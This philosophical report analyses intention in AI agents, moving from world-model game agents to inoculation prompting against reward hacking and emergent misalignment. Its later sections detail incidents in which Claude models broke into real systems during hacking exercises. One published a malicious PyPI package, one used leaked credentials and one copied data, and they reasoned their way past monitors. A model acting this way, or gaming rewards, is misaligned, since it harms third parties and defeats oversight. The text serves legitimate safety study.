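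The agent trained at temperature 1.15 dodged fireballs in both M and Doom, so its behaviour could have been directed at the fireballs in either. As with the robot hand in the last section, one could say that its states represent whatever fits a pattern common to both. That explanation doesn't work for the fireball trick, because nothing in Doom fits the pattern the trick relied on. If the trick was directed at anything, it was directed at M's monsters.

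Teleosemantics complicates this, because M and the controller have different histories. Training selected M's states because they helped predict recordings of Doom, which is a reason to say they are about Doom's fireballs. The robot hand's policy never trained on recordings of a physical cube, so there was no similar reason to say its states were about one. Unlike M, the controller learned only by surviving inside M, and that is how it learned to use M's states.

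M's states also change roles when practice ends. During practice, a fireball appears because M's state makes one likely, so that state can hardly be wrong about what is coming, much as SHRDLU's record could hardly be wrong about where a block was. In Doom, M runs alongside the game, and the same state is only a prediction, which may be wrong about the next frame. The situation is similar for Dreamer 4, in which one network both generates the practice scene and chooses the actions.

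Dreamer 4's network was trained only on Minecraft, so little connects it with real trees except the designers' drawings of them. SIMA 2 is different because it is built on Gemini, which was trained on a great deal of text and many pictures. When someone drew a tree on the screen and told SIMA 2 to find that kind of object and interact with it appropriately, it found a tree in the game and chopped it down.

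One could test what such an agent is concerned with by making a game's items behave unlike the things they depict. For example, wood might come from objects that look like lampposts, while objects shaped like trees are made of stone. If an agent told to get wood learned this and switched to the lampposts, that would suggest it was after the game's wood. If it kept hitting the trees, it would seem to be relying on what they depict. An episode in No Man's Sky suggests a concern with the game's items. When a user asked SIMA 2 what some egg-shaped objects were made of, it walked up to one, used the on-screen text and answered that they appeared to be plants containing carbon. It relied on how the game classified the objects rather than on what they looked like.

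### A tree with no record of its own

Virtual digitalists say a virtual tree is a data structure. This is plausible for Minecraft, which stores what kind of block is at each location. But a generated world may have no separate record of a tree. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3 needs no explicit 3D model of the scene. The article shows frames from a 40-second sequence in which the trees beside an ancient gate stay the same as the camera moves. If the camera turned away, all that remained of the trees would be traces of earlier frames, which Genie 3 can use for up to a minute, and the network's tendency to generate the trees again.

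Other world models retain little about an object once it is out of view. Willison (2024) noted that in Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft, a player who looks straight up at the sky or down at the ground then finds a new world. According to heise online's *Genie 3*, Google's GameNGen, which generates Doom, loses information within seconds about where unseen enemies are and how much ammunition the player has left.

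The digitalist would find it hard to identify the tree with any particular data. The network's connections are the same for every tree in every generated world, and chopping one down doesn't change them. The pixels disappear when the camera turns. The network's activity may be a better candidate, but the same activity probably also helps to produce the gate and the sky. This difficulty also weakens Chalmers's argument from causes. The RuneScape amulet had a record that could be the cause, but in a generated world the whole recent history produces the next frame, and no part of that history is obviously the tree's contribution.

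Chalmers's later, broader definition of a digital object covers the generated tree because the tree depends entirely on data structures. But the gate depends on the same data, so the definition doesn't explain what makes one the tree and the other the gate.

The digitalist's best reply is original to this report. One could edit a world model's internal activity, as researchers edited the Sokoban network's plans. A pattern in that activity, however scattered, would count as the tree if editing it changed how the tree looked from every later viewpoint and what happened when somebody chopped it, but did not affect the gate. The tree would then be a data structure, even though nobody had designed it. The reply would fail if every such edit changed the whole scene.

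One drawback of this reply, even if it succeeds, is that the tree would exist only as long as the pattern did. A tree that the network drew in the same place five minutes later would be a new one, however similar it looked. The reply also doesn't answer Beisbart's objection about the computer that picks random points to estimate an area. Each point would pass the editing test as a virtual pebble, since moving the point changes where the pebble lands. So we can use the test to identify which data a virtual tree would be, but not to decide whether to believe in virtual trees.

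Fictionalists have less trouble here, because fictions are often incomplete. A novel may leave open what is in the heroine's pockets, and a generated world may leave open how many branches a tree has until the camera turns to it. Fictionalists have more trouble with Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, which practised without pictures or an audience. They would have to say that M's codes count as monsters because people designed Doom's monsters and M learned from recordings of them.

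*Virtual and Augmented Realities as Symbolic Assemblies* (2024) traces the word "virtual" to a Latin translation of Aristotle's term for potentiality, the sense in which a tree exists in its seed. A tree behind Genie 3's camera is virtual in this sense too, since the network could produce it but hasn't yet.

An agent can aim at a tree even if no data structure represents it, but it may then be unclear whether the agent has succeeded. In some of the research environments where SIMA 2 trained, a program can check whether the agent has lifted a cube by reading the stored state of the world. For Genie 3, the team relied on a Gemini model to judge the video. Suppose the red mushroom had turned into a slightly different one while the agent was looking at the path. Without a stored mushroom, there might be no fact about whether the agent had reached the one it set out for. This problem differs from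 the one in Sokoban, where the doubt was whether the network kept track of one particular box, because a generated world may contain no particular object to track.

### Rehearsal in imagination

Ha and Schmidhuber call practice in M dreaming, and Hafner and colleagues call practice in their model imagination. If they are right, Dreamer 4 does not chop virtual trees during practice, just as a diver does not perform a dive by going through it in her head. According to *Virtual and Augmented Realities as Symbolic Assemblies*, people simulate in this way all the time to face a situation or experiment with an object, real or fictional. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind used Genie 4 in a similar way. Another model broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that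 researchers could rehearse the task before trying it in the real world.

But people who imagine something can usually decide what happens, like Velleman's children on their sofa-ship. The Doom controller nearly had this power when it extinguished fireballs, and to that extent its practice was like a daydream in which everything goes well. Hafner and colleagues deliberately limited this power in Dreamer 4. The part of the network that receives the current task has access to the generated scene, but the scene is generated without access to that part, so the task can affect what happens only through the agent's actions. In this respect, Dreamer 4 is more like Velleman's visitors to a virtual world, who have to find things out.

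Whether practice counts as imagination also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Ha and Schmidhuber list M as one of the agent's three components, but they also call it the virtual environment in which the agent trains. If M is part of the agent, the practice happens inside the agent, as imagining does, but if the agent is only the controller, it is acting on something outside itself. SIMA 2 is an easier case, because it and Genie 3 are separate networks. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* explains that Genie 3 simulates the results of the agent's actions without any information about its goal. SIMA 2 is therefore acting in a generated world just as much as in an ordinary game. By contrast, when a language model trains on text it has generated, the policy and the world model are the same network, as *Reinforcement Learning* points out.

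Rehearsal also needs a purpose. The diver goes through her dive to prepare for Saturday's competition, and she keeps her muscles still. Dreamer 4's policy produces the same kinds of command when it practices in the learned model and when it plays Minecraft, and the researchers describe no signal that would let it distinguish the two. The researchers are the ones who plan to use the practice later. A closer comparison may be the way an animal's brain replays recent experiences during rest or sleep, which Ha and Schmidhuber mention. This replay helps consolidate memories, and the animal doesn't have to intend it as preparation for anything.

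A diver imagining a dive in her armchair does not intend to enter the water now, and part of the evidence is that she stays still. Dreamer 4 does not hold back its actions in this way when it practises inside its learned model. So if someone thinks it intends to chop down a tree when it plays Minecraft, calling its practice "imagination" is not enough reason to deny that it has the same intention there.

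## Cheating in training under two descriptions

Dreamer 4 had no signal for telling practice from play. A language model's trainers can supply one in the prompt, the text that begins each training task, by telling the model how to regard the task. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that one such remark changed what a model learned from cheating.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, which means earning reward through a fault in the scoring instead of by doing the task. For example, if a coding task counts as solved once a program passes certain tests, a model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Anthropic's models learned the tricks either from hints in the prompt or from invented documents that the researchers had added to earlier training. The researchers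 then trained them on coding tasks where the tricks earned reward.

Models that learned to cheat at code also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training produces broad misconduct. The study measured it with six evaluations, which Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) later adapted for other models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

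Anthropic's researchers repeated the training with an extra line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. The models still cheated, but their misconduct elsewhere largely disappeared. This was the most reliable remedy in the study. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) reports that describing the cheating as worse made misconduct spread more to other situations. The technique of adding a line that requests or excuses unwanted behaviour during training, then removing the line afterwards, is called inoculation prompting.

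### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail them. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then computed a misconduct score from ten measures. Eight were ratings of conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. The other two came from office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that detects misaligned models. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for breaking trading rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. Five training runs without the extra line scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with the line scored about the same as models that had never learned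 to cheat.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had less success with two other families of open models. These models learned to cheat, but the misconduct spread unevenly. With hints in the prompt, misconduct averaged only about 4% to 6% in the most affected runs. The researchers also trained one small model six times, with a different remark about cheating each time. It learned to cheat in every run, and soonest when the prompt asked it to. The worst results in the two office scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against inoculation prompting, because each remark had only one run and the researchers later suspected that the training settings had limited the spread.

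In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated on arithmetic puzzles nearly 100% of the time with an inoculating line in the prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it. But Jose found that simple inoculation prompts that work in toy set-ups don't scale, though some of Anthropic's original researchers still recommend the technique. Qi, Wright and colleagues write in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs, so laboratories also need ways to limit its consequences.

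### The same answers with different instructions

In these experiments the models wrote their own answers, so the extra line could change the answers as well as how the prompt described them. A model that cheats after the prompt has forbidden it may first write that it knows it shouldn't. If the cheating earns reward, training reinforces that sentence too.

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, avoid this problem by training models to imitate fixed answers and changing only the instructions. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the instruction kept the Spanish from becoming a general habit. The model afterwards answered in English, though often still in capitals.

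Tan and colleagues also trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model broadly misaligned. Describing the model as malicious or describing the flaws during training greatly reduced this effect. A placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of flaws did not. Earlier researchers had found that insecure code causes less misalignment when the request presents it as educational. Tan and colleagues conclude that the educational context works as an inoculation.

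In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results for cheating on coding tasks, flattery, abusive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked much worse. The technique can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced flattery far more than telling it to "respond" that way.

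### Practising one thing or another

Carrying a heavy suitcase strengthens a person's arms whether or not the suitcase is stolen. If training by reward worked this way, the same cheating with the same reward would have the same effect on the model, whatever the prompt said. Character seems to develop differently. Someone who steals suitcases at an airport every week gets used to stealing, but an employee who takes them just as stealthily because the airport asked her to test its security does not.

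Anscombe's point that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others explains the difference. Both people intentionally take suitcases, but only one intentionally steals. Similarly, on this argument, what a model learns from cheating depends on what it takes itself to be doing. If it cheats when its trainers want honest work, it may be acting under the description "deceiving the people who set the task", and an office scenario with an opportunity for blackmail offers another chance to do that. If it cheats with permission, it may only be following the odd rules of an exercise, which gives it no practice in deceiving anyone.

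*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* makes the related suggestion that the model infers what role it is playing and keeps to that role in other settings. The result with the harsher prompt also fits, since a model that is told how bad cheating is and cheats anyway has practiced doing something it considers wrong.

If this is correct, and if the model can do anything intentionally, then a training episode is something it does, although the adjustment that follows still happens to it. Similarly, an apprentice practises welding intentionally but doesn't intentionally alter the connections in her brain, even though what she was trying to do may affect how they change.

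### The prompt as part of the calculation

A plainer explanation starts from how training works. In its basic form, training by reward changes a model's adjustable numbers, θ, in proportion to

*A* · ∇ log π(*y* | *x*, *p*).

Here *y* is the answer, *x* the task and *p* the rest of the prompt. π(*y* | *x*, *p*) is the probability that the model gives this answer to this task and prompt, and *A* is how far the answer's reward exceeds the average. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ to make the answer more likely. Since *p* is part of the formula, the same answer and reward can produce different changes to θ under different prompts, and explaining this doesn't require mentioning what the model takes itself to be doing.

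Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model assigns a separate score to each answer. Training then raises the score of a rewarded answer in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the answer's probability before the update. If the cheating answer has a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.60 under one that permits cheating, the increases are proportional to 0.99 and 0.40. A smaller increase has less effect on the model's other behaviour. A prompt that condemns cheating would make it more surprising, so this account also predicts the harsher prompt's effect.

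Surprise can't be the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues did find that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually inoculated better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. But in a fifth case, none of the instructions got the untrained model to cheat, yet they still reduced the cheating it later learned.

The formula also contains no term for who wrote the answer. Two identical copies of a model given the same prompt, answer and value of *A* would change in the same way, even if only one of them had written the answer. Inoculation works on fixed answers, which the model never chose to give. So the effect can't by itself show that a training episode is an action.

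The model's understanding can still matter. The training procedure calculates the change by running the network on the prompt and the answer, so the change depends on the network's internal activity. If part of that activity represents the cheating as permitted, it can affect what the network learns. The argument from Anscombe therefore needs evidence that this representation exists and makes the difference in what the network learns.

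### Fixed phrases and learned associations

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that some of the effect does not depend on the prompt's meaning. A model may learn to behave in a certain way only when a familiar phrase is present. In some of their seven set-ups, irrelevant prompts also suppressed the unwanted behaviour. When they replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, the behaviour often came back. They could not determine how much of the usual effect comes from familiar phrases, and the amount varied greatly between set-ups.

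Inoculation can work without words. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes replacing the prompt with a small add-on to the network that already carries the unwanted trait. The add-on is present only during training and suppresses the trait more strongly than a prompt does. It contains no statement that cheating is acceptable and no other description of the model's situation.

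*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in its inoculation prompts to mark a special environment, then tested the model with related cues in the prompt.

| Cue in the test prompt | Misconduct on familiar kinds of test | Misconduct on unfamiliar kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

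The misconduct often returned even when the prompt said that the model was *not* in the special environment. This is evidence against the explanation that the model misbehaves when it believes it is somewhere misconduct is allowed. It seems to have reacted more to the mention of the environment than to what the prompt said about it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to make such triggers narrower by pairing good examples with neutral, unrelated and negated prompts, so that the model also learns when not to show the trait.

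The placebo instruction is hard to explain if any fixed phrase is enough. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also found that suppressed behaviour returns most strongly under prompts that put the network in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the return better than similarity of wording or of meaning, as measured by a separate program. The finding is only a correlation, from two behaviours in one family of models.

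On a better deflationary account, the prompt's meaning matters, but only through associations the model already has, so the model needs no view about what it is doing in the present task. Earlier training has linked words about permission with harmless behaviour and words about deceit with other misconduct, and the prompt determines which link gets stronger. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation in similar terms, as teaching "a different association between prompts and target behaviors".

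### Separating the two explanations

Jose and Stastny came close to a decisive test by changing what the model appeared to believe instead of putting the message in the prompt. Before training Llama to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favorably, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. If that belief determined how the model understood its own actions, its later cheating should have been fairly harmless.

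The model with the documents became more misaligned than those without them. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the highest score of the ordinary cheating models. Adding an inoculation prompt still helped, although one wording worked unreliably. The documents were more effective at teaching a link the model didn't already have. After reading that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat judged actions that way more often.

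This counts against the idea that a model only has to believe cheating is acceptable. It doesn't refute the argument from Anscombe, because a general opinion differs from the description under which somebody acts. A clerk may sincerely say that stealing from large companies harms nobody, and still know that she is stealing when she empties the till. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer use what a model says about cheating to establish how it regards its own cheating. The documents may also have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct, as Jose and Stastny suspect. They slightly increased misconduct even before the model learned to cheat.

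A cleaner experiment would keep the wording of the prompt the same and change only whether it implies that cheating is allowed. Suppose every prompt contains two lists of task numbers, one for tasks where cheating is allowed and one for tasks where it is forbidden. The lists change each time, so no number becomes associated with permission. One copy of the model trains on cheating answers to permitted tasks, and another trains on the same answers to forbidden tasks. The researchers use only answers that the model initially found equally likely in both cases, so that neither copy trains on more surprising answers than the other. They then test both copies without any lists.

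If misconduct spreads equally in the two copies, the cause is probably an association with the words about cheating that appear in both copies' training. If it spreads much further in the copy that trained on forbidden tasks, that association can't explain the difference. The researchers could then look for an internal state that tracks whether the current task is permitted and reverse it during training, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban network's plans. If the spread depended on the edited state instead of the prompt, that state would be a good candidate for what the model takes itself to be doing.

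A sceptic could still say that looking up a number is only a more complicated text pattern, but the disagreement would be much narrower. A network that works out whether a particular act is allowed, and therefore learns something different from that act, has much of what the argument from Anscombe requires. It might still lack the special knowledge of its own actions that she also demanded.

### A game-playing policy without language

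The CoinRun agent can't read an instruction saying that running past coins is acceptable, but a coloured border around the screen could serve the same purpose. In a similar experiment with names, Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish did, although "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. An inoculation can therefore depend on an association that researchers have just taught the model, and a game-playing agent could learn one too.

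For instance, researchers could teach an agent to fetch the coin when there is no border and to run to the end of the level when there is a red border. They would then reward three copies of the agent for running past coins to the end, one with a red border, one with an unfamiliar green border and one with no border. Finally, they would remove the borders and see which copies still fetched coins. If only the copy trained with the red border did, inoculation would extend to an agent without language. If the copy trained with the green border fetched them just as often, the agent would only have learned to associate its new behaviour with a colour.

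Even a clear success with the red border would not show that the agent regarded its running in any particular way. Hindsight Experience Replay, a method Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, illustrates why. When an agent tries to reach one place and ends up in another, the method stores the attempt again with the second place labelled as the goal. The agent learns from the new label, but the label can't describe what the agent was trying to do, because the method added it afterwards.

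A border alone probably could not reproduce the broader result found in language models. Misconduct spread from code to blackmail because the models already connected the two, presumably from reading what people have written about cheating and deceit. A policy trained only on CoinRun has no such connection, and its levels contain nobody to deceive. It could learn to run past coins only when the border is red, but it has no way to treat this as dishonest or permitted.

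## Claude models that attacked real systems and called them simulated

Unlike a CoinRun policy, a language model can write about whether its surroundings are real. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during mock break-in exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model kept writing that everything it reached was simulated. If it was honestly mistaken, it probably did not intend to attack anything real.

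### Four exercises that reached the internet

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, a common test of hacking skill. The model is given an invented scenario and has to find a secret piece of text, the "flag", on a target machine. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and a much longer analysis. The four incidents consist of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. None of the prompts said which systems the models were allowed to attack.

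Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet within about 30 actions. It then decided to attack the invented company by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It took more than 1,300 actions to get the account it needed. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

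Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that the registry's defence against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It also wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be "NOT okay", but then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

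Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. After failing to find the flag on the intended machine, it came across a company with nearly the same name as the invented one. It wrote that the company's website was real, but assumed that the site belonged to the exercise because the model could reach it. It attacked the company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it copied users' data and deleted an account.

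An unreleased research model lost access to its target machine when the exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) about whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

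The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had made its own target unreachable by mistake. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the attacks as part of the exercise, and in 1% it considered that the target might be unrelated to the exercise.

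### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

The July report said that the models had acted under a "false belief" about what was part of the exercise. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the claim about Mythos 5 as fact, reporting that the model had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

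Anthropic had based this claim on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it acts or answers. In September it withdrew the claim, saying that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It did not accuse Mythos 5 of lying and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

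The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean that the activity was permitted. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

A stated belief can differ from an operative one, which guides a person's actions. A man may insist that a rope bridge is safe and still refuse to cross it. Mythos 5 said the internet was simulated and seemed to act on that belief. But it might have acted the same way if it had known the internet was real and had not cared. Observing its behavior could not show which explanation was right, just as observing the CoinRun agent in its training levels could not show what goal it was pursuing. Anthropic therefore changed the evidence the model saw and checked whether its actions changed.

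### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. It showed each output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In its reasoning, it treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

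This shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but the comparison is a little unfair. The copies saw single outputs without the preceding context, whereas Mythos 5 had read in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Suppose the prompt made it 1,000 to 1 sure of that, and each new output was twice as likely if the system was real as if it was simulated. If the outputs were independent, ten of them would bring the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But they were not independent, because a careful replica would make all its outputs look real. An agent could therefore reasonably have kept believing it was in a simulation after ten outputs, but it should have started to test whether the system was a replica, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

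The model's answers to questions are harder to defend. Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing.

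The wording of the question also affected how often Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm. In one comparison, it did so in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the researchers called the question a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to at most 1% or 2%.

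### Changing the evidence

Anthropic next used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They added details, such as information about certificates, that made the system look either more real or more simulated.

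At action 67, the model wrote in about 11% of reruns without added evidence that the target might be real. It did so in 88% of reruns with evidence of a real system, and almost never with evidence of a simulation. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns in each condition. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the added evidence again made no clear difference. In one rerun, the model wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and described itself as "proceeding regardless".

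At the end of these reruns, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in only 17% of cases with the added evidence of a real system and 10% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 88% therefore does not mean that the model had become convinced the system was real, since it could write that a system might be real without concluding that somebody might get hurt.

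The effect was much larger when the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica. The model did not upload the package by the original route in any rerun, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

It isn't clear how long this effect would have lasted. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The line about the public internet also came very close to the action, so it would be useful to test it several turns earlier.

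### How much weight the tests can bear

Each of these methods has a weakness. A chain of thought may leave out things that influenced the model, and the model's answers to questions depend on how they are asked. Resampling doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, but the edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may lead it to continue. In longer reruns, another Claude model had to invent the systems' replies. Language models also graded most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The detailed findings about Mythos 5 all start from one transcript.

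Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns it into short written explanations. For 44 of 234 actions at which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the explanation suggested that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. For some of the model's answers to questions, the explanations described it as building a justification for continuing. But the tool can produce false explanations, and the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these explanations may only summarise its text. Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

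All these figures come from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. No findings from that investigation appear to have been public by 5 November 2026. METR published a report on Anthropic that day, but it covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

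### What changed the other models' behaviour

Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than whether the target was real. During the attack, it answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. The researchers then edited its transcript in different ways.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
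|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is what one would expect if the model was acting on its assumption about permission. It already accepted what the business record showed, so it had no reason to stop. The notice contradicted the assumption, and the attacks nearly stopped. The assumption was still careless. The model questioned it in only 1.5% of reruns of key moments, but when the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had authorised an attack on a real company's system.

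The research model rarely repeated its decision to stop. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never backed off when an invented company replaced the real one. When Anthropic wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning, the model always backed off if that sentence stated that the situation was real, never if it stated that the internet was simulated, and in 14% of cases if it was neutral.

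Its interpretation of the evidence was also biased, though less so than Mythos 5's. A separate copy judged that 66% of what the model had found while investigating pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had judged that 31% did. When the researchers later suggested that it had been biased, it always at least partly agreed.

The research model also seems to have been inclined to quit. When the researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up. If the exercises had allowed the models to do so, two of the four incidents might not have happened.

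### Which system the model meant to enter

If Mythos 5 intended anything, it intended to publish a package on the registry that its commands reached. Its reasons form the kind of series that Anscombe's question "Why?" brings out. It looked for money to get a phone number, which it wanted for an email address. It wanted the address to open an account, the account to upload the package, and the upload to capture the flag. When one method failed, it tried another, and it eventually found a free email service that didn't require a phone number.

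The registry was PyPI, but that doesn't mean Mythos 5 intended to publish a package on the real PyPI. Similarly, Anscombe's hunter doesn't intend to shoot his father, even though his father is the thing behind the leaves. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed the registry was a replica, then the registry was the material object of its intention, but Mythos 5 did not act under the description "attacking a real registry".

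A model that mistook a real system for a simulated one would still have been right about what kind of thing it was doing. A server in a mock company is an actual computer that checks passwords, and a model that gets past the check has really got in, whereas OpenAI's simulated hand never gripped anything. The exercise is harmless because the owner has agreed to the break-in and no outsider depends on the machine. Calling the system "simulated" is therefore mainly a claim about whose it is and who could suffer. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake without any talk of simulation. It knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to the break-in.

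Mythos 5 meant the package for the invented company, but 15 security scanners also installed it. The model's plan didn't need those installations, so they were side effects by the test that Ward and colleagues propose. However, one scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the database of the firm that ran the scanner. The model was then acting on the firm's system intentionally, even if it believed the firm was part of the exercise.

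### Mistake of fact and wilful blindness

A woman who leaves a restaurant with somebody else's coat because she thinks it is hers isn't a thief, since theft requires an intention to take what belongs to another. In criminal law this is called a mistake of fact. A sincere mistake can often be a defence to a crime that requires intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable, but when negligence is enough for the crime, it normally has to be reasonable as well.

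A person in Mythos 5's position could use this defence if charged with knowingly entering a system without permission, because the system would have been part of the exercise if her belief had been true. The defence requires a sincere belief, so a prosecutor would ask whether she really believed it or had deliberately avoided finding out.

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth. Suppose a courier is paid a large sum to carry a locked suitcase across a border. He strongly suspects that it contains drugs and deliberately doesn't look inside. Courts can treat him as though he knew. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced the law in many American states. Under the code, a person counts as knowing a fact if he "is aware of a high probability" of it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist".

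The exception protects someone who reached a sincere belief through bad reasoning. If Mythos 5 actually believed the registry was simulated, its failure to run tests would not make it wilfully blind, however convenient the belief was. If it thought the registry was probably real and avoided checking, the rule would apply. Its answers fit neither description well, because they changed depending on where in the transcript it was asked and how the question was worded.

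Recklessness requires less than knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code it means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so even a small probability can be enough if the harm is serious. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the registry is real, *b* is the value of capturing the flag in a simulation and *h* is the harm done if the registry is real. If capturing the flag this way has no value in the real world, continuing is worth

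(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*.

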